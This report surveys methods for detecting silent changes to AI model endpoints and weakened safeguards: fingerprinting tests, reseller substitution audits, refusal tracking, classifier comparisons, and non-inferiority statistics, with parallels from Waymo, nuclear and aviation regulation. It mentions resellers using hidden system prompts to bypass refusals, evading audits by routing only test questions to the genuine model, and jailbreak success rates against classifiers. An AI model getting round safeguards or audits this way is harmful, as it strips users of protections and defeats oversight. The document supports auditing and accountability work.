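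The group then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. This is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes were to models whose weights anyone can download. Each provider decides how to run such models, so an endpoint can change even though customers might expect it to be especially stable because the original file stays the same.

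The researchers could not confirm what had happened. When they asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed. This suggests an update to the software that turns numbers into text.

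The method's main limitation is that most endpoints do not return log probabilities. The group could reach 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

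### Prompts balanced between two answers

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) describe B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so it normally gives the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. The model may then answer "A" on one try and "B" on the next. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears.

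The auditor finds these prompts by trial and error, sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then samples each one 50 times to record its normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt is evenly split between two answers, all three replies will match by chance one time in four. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is one in 1,024, so if every prompt gives a single answer, the model has very probably changed. The researchers use a graded version of this rule that measures how far the mix of answers has moved.

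At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year and reach an accuracy of 0.9 on altered models. The best older method that uses only text reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT found suitable prompts for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so it works on far more of them than log probability tracking does. It failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because an auditor cannot see the first token the model writes.

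The group also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. It could confirm one of these changes from public records. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI had announced this in its changelog, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old name and received answers from the new model.

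### Resellers that may substitute another model

Many customers reach models through resellers, which offer several companies' products under one account. A dishonest reseller can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. It could also add a hidden system prompt that gets around the model's refusals, so the customer may lose safeguards that the developer never removed.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for unannounced model changes that relies on models being poor at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number or a colour from a list, each model favours certain options. The auditor asks the developer's own endpoint five such questions, 1,000 times each, and stores the results. To check a reseller, the auditor asks it each question 50 times and compares the two sets of choices. A chi-squared test gives a p-value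 for each question, and a formula combines the five so that one very uneven result can count heavily.

The researchers tested all 240 pairings of a claimed model and a substitute among 16 current models. Nearly all the substitutions were clearly detectable, even between models from the same family. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

For those four models, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But this average includes 15 dishonest cases for every honest one, so errors on honest resellers barely lower it. The test could wrongly flag honest resellers 5% of the time, the rate its threshold allows, and still be correct in more than 99.5% of all cases. A customer should therefore repeat the audit before accusing a reseller.

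Harmless differences in settings can also cause a failed audit. When Miao and colleagues added a simple instruction, such as to answer directly or in lowercase, DeepSeek's genuine model failed the test at least 99% of the time. A reseller could cheat by recognising the five questions and sending only those to the real model. Auditors can make this harder by writing their own questions.

### Tracking refusals directly

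A fingerprint doesn't measure how a model treats sensitive requests. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks this over time. It covers 421 social issues, from gun policy to censorship in China, using 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the system asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page and counts the refusals. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier once a week. Because the classifier's results are recorded separately, the researchers can sometimes tell whether the model or the classifier changed.

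Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, but other changes came without notice. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation classifier showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

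Each of these percentages is based on a few pages. If the topic of Israel's global image has ten pages, GPT-4.1 went from refusing two to refusing six, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.17. With 421 topics tracked, some will change that much by chance.

The evidence on abortion is stronger because the researchers repeated several prompts 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 of 100 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. The researchers had no set of 100 replies from August, so they could not measure how much the refusal rate had risen.

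Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints, apparently including GPT-4.1, in the same year, and their alarm never went off. OpenAI may have changed a filter outside the model, or altered the model too slightly to trigger their strict alarm. Some of the rise in refusals may also have been noise. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

AI Watchman measures how models behave, but mostly on harmless text, so a fall in refusals could be an improvement. GPT-5 also tends to paraphrase or leave out a passage without openly refusing, and Dai and colleagues do not count this as a refusal. To find a weakened safeguard, an auditor could test on the same schedule with prompts that the model should refuse.

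### What a fingerprint can miss

When a fingerprint changes, the auditor knows that something about the service is different, but not whether safety fell. The provider may have bought new chips or trained the model to resist a new jailbreak. Missing the removal of a safeguard is a more dangerous error. If a company removes a separate classifier without changing the model's weights, the letter "x" will produce the same probabilities as before.

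Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights but not classifiers, so if Anthropic's endpoints returned log probabilities, a harmless one-letter prompt would probably get matching values from both.

| Change behind the name | Fingerprint | Repeated sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights or lower precision | Usually moves | Show it only if conduct changes |
| Edited system prompt | Often moves | Show it only if conduct changes |
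| Classifier removed or loosened | Stays the same | Show it if they used to trigger the classifier |
| A small share of requests sent to another model | May stay the same | May miss it |
| New chips, same model | May move | Rarely react |

An auditor can cover part of this gap by rerunning a few dozen prompts that currently trigger a classifier. Some services make the results easy to record. For example, when one of Fable 5's new classifiers blocks a developer's request, Anthropic returns a reason with a standard category. If 40 of 50 prompts triggered the biology classifier in May and only 10 do in August, the auditor has good reason to investigate, even if the fingerprint is unchanged.

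### Setting the alarm

A fingerprint is most sensibly used as a cheap alarm that triggers a full safety retest. The retest requires a baseline saved before the change. If the alarm goes off too often, the extra retests would waste the money it was meant to save. An auditor who tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, about 438 of them will raise a false alarm even if the endpoint never changes.

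A better significance level is the number of false alarms you can accept in a year divided by the number of tests you run in that year. For one false alarm a year on one endpoint with 8,760 tests a year, the level is 1/8,760, or about 0.011%. For one false alarm a year across 189 such endpoints, it is about one in 1.7 million.

| Rule | False alarms per endpoint per year |
|---|---|
| Every hour at the 5% level | 438 |
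| Every hour at the 1% level | 88 |
| Every hour at the 1% level, confirmed by a second test on fresh readings | About 1 |
| Every hour at the 0.011% level | About 1 |
| Once a day at the 0.1% level | About 0.4 |

The confirmation rule works because two independent tests at the 1% level will both raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 times. It is probably the best choice for an auditor with a small budget, since the second test is needed only after an alarm. The second test has to use new readings, because if the two tests share most of their data, the same run of odd readings can trigger both.

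A very strict level also requires more data. With four readings from each period, as in the Monday and Tuesday example, the p-value cannot fall below 0.029, however much the model has changed. Taking 24 readings from each period allows a far lower p-value, but the software then has to try many more than 8,760 random divisions to measure a level of 0.011%.

In their hourly trial, Chauvin and colleagues based the alarm on each endpoint's own history rather than on p-values. Every hour they calculated the distance *S* between the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. The first condition prevents false alarms on endpoints whose readings normally vary a lot, and the second filters out small shifts.

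This is a very strict rule. A distance of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the distance in the Monday and Tuesday example was only 0.145. The trial probably missed many small changes, and the high accuracy on altered models does not apply at this threshold. A lower threshold would suit an auditor who watches one important endpoint and can accept a few unnecessary retests.

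After a confirmed alarm, the auditor can check the provider's changelog and see whether other providers of the same model show a change on the same day. If only one provider shows a change, its equipment or settings are the more likely cause. The auditor then runs the sensitive prompts, followed by the full retest. Running the full retest on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, is also useful because some weakened safeguards will never trigger the alarm.

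### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

Companies can also add restrictions that users cannot see. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not tell users when it was enforcing its restriction on building rival frontier models. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged question, but less well. By contrast, users got a notice when the biology safeguards handed a question to an older model.

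Willison (2026) quoted the original passage from the system card on his blog the next day. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that it would limit the model's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or using lightweight retraining.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics found the paragraph disclosing the hidden limit in the 319-page system card within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the limit "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

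Anthropic's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, shows why a developer might prefer to hide a safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with few false alarms. This is a real advantage, but it leaves customers not knowing when to distrust an answer. A researcher might abandon a good idea because the safeguard had made the model give poor advice about it.

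Anthropic kept the restriction but now visibly sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, accepts that Anthropic had a legitimate reason to restrict such work and calls only the concealment a serious mistake. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and described the revision in a changelog. Readers of the current card can learn that an earlier version existed, but they need an archived copy to read the original wording.

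Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A test prompt containing only the letter "x" would not have triggered it. A tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of sending even one that was affected, and might not have recognised the weaker answer.

Someone who already suspected the restriction could have detected it by giving Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same tasks, some on training large models and others on equally difficult programming, and having graders score the answers blind. If Fable 5 had done better than Opus 4.8 on the other programming tasks but worse on those about training models, a hidden restriction would have been a plausible explanation.

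## Deciding whether a removal made the product less safe

After confirming that a safeguard is gone or weaker, an investigator needs to find out whether anyone is in more danger. Sometimes nobody is, or at least no test can detect the difference, as when Tesla's Model 3 regained its safety ratings without radar. It helps to ask five questions in order, because the early ones often need only documents and the later ones need tests.

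1. What hazard did the layer address? The answer should name an injury and the conditions in which it happens, such as hitting a pedestrian in fog. If the product can no longer cause that injury, the investigation can stop here.
2. What covers the hazard now? A chatbot that has stopped giving medical disclaimers may still tell patients to see a doctor.
3. Do the remaining layers fail on the same inputs? If they do, having several of them adds little.
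4. What does a test on rare and hard cases show? Backup layers matter most in these cases, and an average over ordinary ones can hide a large loss.
5. Who bears any added risk? A customer can knowingly accept a cheaper product with a weakness, but a pedestrian has no say in it.

### Waymo's smaller sensor set

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, began driverless operation with its sixth-generation system in February 2026. The system has far fewer sensors than the fifth generation, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

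| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidar (measures distance with lasers) | 5 | 4 |
| Radar | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

The hazards differ by sensor. Cameras read traffic lights and signs, and some of the fifth generation's cameras helped the car see past a truck in front. Radar still works in bad weather, as Waymo (2020) explained. Tesla gave up a whole kind of sensor, while Waymo kept all three kinds and every radar unit. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls having several kinds "indispensable".

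Waymo (2024) says the remaining sensors have overlapping views all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away, and that it kept its "safety-critical redundancies". Waymo (2026) adds that covering the surroundings takes fewer of its new 17-megapixel cameras than it would 5- or 8-megapixel ones. It also says that the cameras clean themselves and that lidar and radar take over where a camera's view is limited.

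This is a good argument, because cameras tend to fail together in glare or heavy rain, so the removed cameras would often have been blinded too. It is weaker for faults that affect one camera at a time. Mud on one of 13 cameras blocks a larger share of the car's view than mud on one of 29. Lidar and radar can still detect a pedestrian in the blocked area, but they cannot read the colour of a traffic light. Only another camera can do that, and Waymo does not appear to have published a map of where its cameras overlap.

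Independent evidence covers only the older cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles. But the data end in 2024, before the sixth generation carried anyone without a driver. Waymo's safety page has newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, but the headline results combine all hardware versions. Waymo correctly explains that splitting the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power, but combining them could hide a worse record for the new vans.

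Waymo's commercial fleet had only about 300 sixth-generation vans, called Ojais, in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). If each van drives 50,000 miles a year, together they will cover 15 million miles a year. Waymo's fleet has had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a year of driving would probably be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Ruling out a 25% increase would take nearly 150 million miles, or about ten years at that fleet size.

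Recalls have not pointed to the missing sensors either. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers both generations, and extra cameras would not have helped a car that had already detected the hazard. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on a July recall over freeway construction zones, lists only the fifth generation, but the newer vans may have driven little on freeways.

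There is no public evidence that Waymo's sixth-generation system is less safe than its fifth, but there is also no independent evidence that it is as safe. Waymo saves money on parts, while passengers and other road users would bear any added risk.

### A cheaper classifier

Anthropic replaced a safeguard partly to save computing, and it published enough figures to check the result. Its Constitutional Classifiers are programs that look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded without the first-generation classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. But the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

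Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor adds about 1% to compute. Most of the reduction comes from a probe, a small calculation on internal activity the model already produces. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this system with an implementation of the old design.

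| Measure | Old design | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 3.5 |
| Serious flaws that paid testers found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found about a quarter as many serious flaws per attempt in the successor as in the old design, which is encouraging. But if the two systems were equally easy to break, the successor would still do this well or better by luck about 15% of the time. Its true rate could plausibly be 0.024 flaws per thousand attempts, which is worse than the 0.019 measured for the old design. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between the tests. When it announced the successor, the company did not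 report a result for the 10,000 jailbreaks it had used in 2025, which would have been a more direct comparison.

The reduction in needless refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model across 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by about a third.

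The new system's two parts make fairly different mistakes. On jailbreaks collected from human testers, the probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the larger classifier receives only what the probe passes on. If the probe misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the classifier misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses about 6%. If both checked every exchange, either could block an answer, and their failures were independent, the system would miss 0.05%. This compute-saving design therefore depends heavily on setting the probe to pass on anything slightly suspicious.

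Anthropic and its customers get the savings, while the public would bear the risk of a missed weapons request. The successor is probably at least as strong as the old design, based on the published evidence, but the hazard is serious enough that it would be worth testing both on the same attacks to make sure.

### Fewer refusals and safe completions

Anyone counting refusals would have recorded the loss of a safeguard when OpenAI changed how it trains its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer fully or decline. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's answers, penalising unsafe ones in proportion to how dangerous they are and rewarding helpful ones, including those that redirect the user or leave out usable instructions.

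The difference between training a model to refuse and training it to give safe completions matters most for dual-use questions, which can serve innocent or harmful purposes. A student and an arsonist might ask the same question about how a fuel ignites. A model trained to refuse either answers in full or declines, depending on the user's apparent intent, so an arsonist who seems innocent gets a full answer. A safe completion could explain the chemistry to both and leave out the practical details.

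OpenAI, testing its own method, found that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts than the earlier o3, that its mistakes were less severe and that it was more helpful. Ford and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, although they used different prompts and did not compare it with o3. A product that refuses less can therefore be either safer or less safe, so a tester has to grade how harmful its answers are. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusals and adds explanations and safer alternatives.

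### The non-inferiority test

A company that replaces a safeguard usually wants to show that the new version is no worse, but an ordinary significance test cannot show this. The test starts from the assumption that the versions are equally safe, and with a small sample it often fails to detect even a doubling of the harmful-response rate, so a company could pass by testing less.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin. The tester then needs enough evidence to reject that. *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out the hypotheses for outcomes where higher is better. For harmful-response rates, where lower is better, they become:

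H₀: *p*(new) − *p*(old) ≥ *m*

H₁: *p*(new) − *p*(old) < *m*

Here *m* is the margin. The tester takes the upper end of a confidence interval as the highest plausible rise and checks whether it is below *m*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test for comparing an established model with one that has another advantage, such as a lower cost.

If both versions really have the same harmful-response rate *p*, the number of prompts needed per version for 80% power at a one-sided 5% level is roughly

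*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

For a rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, this is 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.000025, or about 4,900 prompts. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point raises the number to about 19,600. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which would require about 6,200 prompts for the half-point margin. Pairing the prompts can reduce these numbers.

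These invented results show how the two tests can disagree:

| Prompts per version | Harmful answers, old | Harmful answers, new | Ordinary test | Highest plausible rise | Within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 3 | No significant difference | 1.3 points | Not shown |
| 4,900 | 49 | 54 | No significant difference | 0.4 points | Yes |
| 4,900 | 49 | 60 | No significant difference | 0.6 points | Not shown |
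| 4,900 | 49 | 98 | Significant rise | 1.4 points | No |

With 300 prompts, the two versions did equally well, but the new one's true rate could still be more than double the old one's. In a similar example on Waymo's safety page, half of a class of 20 fail an exam that 30% of pupils in the district fail. The difference is not statistically significant, but a parent would be unwise to conclude that the class is doing fine. "Not shown" also doesn't mean that the new version is worse. In the third row, it may be slightly worse or just as safe, and only testing with more prompts can show which.

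The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data, and the choice is a judgement about harm. If the old version gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, a margin of half a percentage point allows up to 50% more harmful answers, or 5,000 more per million harmful requests. Margins from other fields can be very unsuitable. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia that allowed a margin of 8 percentage points. With that margin, a chatbot's rate of harmful answers could rise from 1% to almost 9% and the new version would still count as non-inferior.

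Hard cases need their own margin. Suppose 5% of the prompts are well disguised, and the new version's failure rate on these rises from 4% to 12% while its rate on the others stays the same. The overall rate rises by 0.4 points, which is within the margin, although anyone who disguises a request well is now three times as likely to succeed.

### A scale of claims

The scale below ranks five claims from the one that is usually easiest to prove to the hardest. Three are the claims that people tend to conflate in complaints, and the other two are about text and behaviour.

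| Claim | Evidence needed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The text changed | Dated copies of both versions | The company's summary of the revision |
| A safeguard is absent | Inspection, internal records, a direct test of the layer or the maker's confirmation | A missing entry in a list of features |
| Behaviour changed | The same inputs to both versions, with a difference too large for chance | A few screenshots |
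| Harm rose | More injuries per mile or per user; failing that, a higher harmful-response rate for the whole product, reported as added risk | A worse score for one layer |
| The maker concealed the change | Evidence of what it knew, and a search of everything it told users and regulators | Silence in one announcement |

An investigator does not have to prove every claim in turn. The leak about Tesla's steering controller, for example, supported the second and fifth claims but not the fourth.

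Suppose a reporter reads that Waymo cut its sensors by 42% and writes that the new taxis are less safe. The parts count shows that the car has fewer sensors, but not that it has lost a kind of protection, let alone that it is less safe. A careful reporter would look for injuries per mile by hardware version, find that none have been published, and report both the reduction and the missing data. The claim that the taxis are less safe might later turn out to be right, but for now it is unsupported.

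A product can become less safe even when all its safety components are still in place. In 2025, some of Waymo's fifth-generation cars drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software versions from the 20 August release through the last one before 5 November. No collisions resulted, and all the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working. An inspector who compared a car from July with one from September would have found the same cameras, lidar and radar. A tester could have checked for a change in behaviour by driving both software versions up to a parked school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo may have weakened an existing check or introduced a new error, but the tester could have reported the change without knowing which.

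### Reporting fairly

Before publishing, an investigator should send the maker the exact claim and the evidence for it, with a deadline for reply. Two weeks is reasonable for a technical finding, or a day or two if people are in immediate danger. The maker may know of a replacement safeguard that outsiders cannot see, or may notice that the tester used the wrong endpoint. The published account should include the maker's answer, even if the investigator disagrees with it. If the maker does not reply, the account should say so without treating the silence as proof of concealment.

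The investigator should publish the evidence with the claim, except for material that would help someone exploit the gap. If a weapons classifier has stopped working, the investigator should first tell the company privately, then publish the failure rate without the prompts that got through.

Corrections should be dated and easy to find. Anthropic's page on its first classifiers is a good example. In February 2025 the company invited the public to try to break them and added four dated updates to the page that month. It reported that one participant had found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. It also disclosed that its automatic grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Anthropic fixed the errors and regraded the two participants who had come closest to finishing.

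A correction may also have to change the claim. If an investigator reports that harm rose and then finds that the grader was wrong more often on the new version, the evidence may still show that behaviour changed. The investigator should then limit the headline to that claim and tell the maker and anyone known to have repeated the original claim.

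## How existing safety law treats a weakened safeguard

Whether a maker has to tell anyone before it weakens a safeguard depends largely on its industry. A US nuclear plant needs permission to remove one of two emergency generators, but a US carmaker can leave a backup part out of next year's model without asking, provided the car still meets federal standards. Lawmakers have tried three approaches: requiring approval before the change, comparing the overall safety of the old and new versions, and setting a fixed minimum standard.

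### Nuclear plants

Section 50.59 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations sets out which changes plant operators can make on their own. Its text, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines a change as "a modification or addition to, or removal from" the plant or its procedures that affects a design function. The baseline for judging a change is the plant's safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the equipment and shows that the plant can withstand certain accidents.

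The operator first uses eight criteria to decide whether it needs approval. Suppose a plant has two backup diesel generators, and either one is enough if the plant loses outside electricity. Each fails one time in 100, and they fail independently, so both fail one time in 10,000. The operator wants to remove one to save on maintenance.

| The operator needs approval if the change would | Removing one generator |
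|---|---|
| Raise the frequency of an accident already analysed by more than a minimal amount | Yes. A total loss of power becomes 100 times as likely |
| Raise the likelihood of an equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount | Yes. The plant loses redundancy |
| Raise the consequences of an accident or a malfunction by more than a minimal amount (two criteria) | Only if the calculated radiation dose rises |
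| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria) | Probably. One failed generator can now cause a blackout |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Not directly |
| Depart from the method of calculation in the safety report | No, if the operator keeps the same method |

One "yes" is enough. The operator would also need approval if the licence's technical specifications required both generators, as they probably would.

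The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, wrote guidance on what "minimal" means. The NRC endorsed it in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). Under a February 2000 draft (NEI, 2000), an operator may raise an accident's frequency without approval by up to 10%, or by more if the result stays below one in a million per year. The likelihood of a malfunction may at most double. But any change that reduces redundancy, diversity, separation or independence needs approval, regardless of the calculated increase.

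The 10% limit can be the stricter of the two. If the operator replaced both generators with cheaper ones that fail 1.5 times in 100, each would be within the factor-of-two limit. But both would fail together 2.25 times in 10,000, so blackouts would become more than twice as frequent and the operator would need approval. To stay within the 10% limit, each generator could fail only about 5% more often than the original.

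An operator can sometimes replace an automatic safeguard with a person. Under the draft guidance, it must add the person's action to its procedures and training, and show that staff can complete it in time under the expected workload and conditions. It must also consider whether staff could recover from a mistake. Tesla dropped the second steering controller on the grounds that a driver would take over. That reasoning might have passed a test like this, but Tesla was not required to meet one. Boeing would have had trouble passing, since one of its own test pilots had responded to MCAS far more slowly than the company assumed other pilots would.

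Under the test for consequences, the calculated dose may rise without approval by at most a tenth of the gap between its present value and the legal limit, and it must stay within a lower guideline. In two of NEI's examples, the limit is 300 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid and the guideline is 75 rem. One plant's dose can rise from 50 to 70 rem without approval. Another's can't rise from 25 to 65 rem, although it would still be lower than the first plant's, because the increase is more than a tenth of the gap.

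Small losses can add up because the rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety report, so each new change is compared with the plant as already modified. Eight successive increases of 10% would more than double an accident's frequency. When the NRC was drafting the current rule, its advisory committee asked it to explain how it would manage incremental changes, and said that the 10% figure for consequences lacked sufficient justification. The guideline caps the dose, but the 10% test sets no similar cap on an accident's frequency.

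If the operator needs approval for a change, the NRC gives public notice and people can request a hearing. Otherwise the operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a brief description of its changes at least every 24 months. The rule allows a loss of safety if the NRC approves it first, which the NRC can do if the plant would still meet its other requirements.

### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in January 2010 and January 2011 without a licence amendment, relying on section 50.59. These generators use heat from the reactor's water to make steam. On 31 January 2012, one of them leaked. The radiation dose to the public was about 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100, but inspectors found unexpected wear in more than 100 tubes. Edison retired the plant in June 2013.

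Critics asked why the NRC had not reviewed such a large replacement beforehand. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014) examined whether Edison had needed an amendment and whether a review could have caught the problem. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that there was "no assurance" the NRC was right in 2009 to think no amendment was needed. A former NRC regional official told the inspector general that the design was flawed and that the agency would not have approved it.

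NRC staff disagreed about how much this mattered. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, called the problems with section 50.59 "tangential" to the technical cause, a design error that had produced more severe conditions inside the generators than expected. They also stressed that section 50.59 determines only who reviews a change, and that Edison had to verify the design whether or not the change needed a license amendment. The NRC found that Edison had failed to do so.

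An amendment would have put the design in front of NRC reviewers, but they would have started from the same faulty calculations and might not have noticed the errors. The official's view that the NRC would have rejected the design also came after the tubes had failed.

The inspector general's findings on paperwork are harder to dispute. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, San Onofre submitted six updates to its safety report over ten years, and NRC staff documented reviews of only two. The agency recommended that staff review reports of unapproved changes within 90 days, but some reports waited a year or longer. Earlier inspections had also found that the safety report omitted many changes made to the old steam generators over 25 years. A comparison with an outdated baseline can miss the removal of a safeguard even if the operator follows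 every other step.

### From no increase to a small one

The NRC has loosened section 50.59 before. Until 1999, a change could require approval just because it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident. Operators applied the old criteria inconsistently, and NRC (1999) records the staff's proposal to allow minimal increases without approval.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to let operators show that an increase is minimal by estimating, for the whole plant, how often the core would be damaged and how often a large, early release of radiation would follow. Operators would still have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth.

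Suppose a change raises the frequency of one accident from two to three per million years, and one such accident in 100 damages the core. The accident becomes 50% more frequent, so the change needs approval under the present test. But if all causes together damage the core 20 times per million years, the change adds only 0.01 to that number, or 0.05%, which an operator could reasonably call minimal. The new route would save effort on changes that hardly matter, but the result would depend on the risk model, and models are often weakest on common-cause failures.

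The NRC would also let operators change some of their calculation methods without its approval, if it had already approved their program for checking such methods. It argues that the current rule discourages operators from adopting better tools. It estimates that the entire proposal, which covers much more than section 50.59, would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting. It does not say in its summary how much of this would come from section 50.59.

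Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 16 July as the proposal's publication date and 31 August as the deadline for comments. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

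### Aircraft

An aircraft maker needs FAA approval for a changed design, but the agency mainly compares the change with its rules rather than with the previous aircraft. Under section 21.101, *Designation of applicable regulations* (eCFR), the change and the areas it affects must normally meet the rules in force when the maker applies.

The maker may use older rules in three main cases: the FAA finds that the change is not significant, an area is unaffected by the change, or meeting the current rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. The older rules can't predate those in the aircraft's original certificate. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA sets special conditions for a novel feature that current rules don't cover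 adequately. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the maker needs a new certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA must investigate substantially the whole aircraft.

An earlier version of the rule, preserved in FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let aircraft makers choose between current regulations and those in the original certificate. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that the agency tightened the rule because makers were producing fewer new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. Without that change, a maker could have kept selling an aircraft built largely to decades-old regulations.

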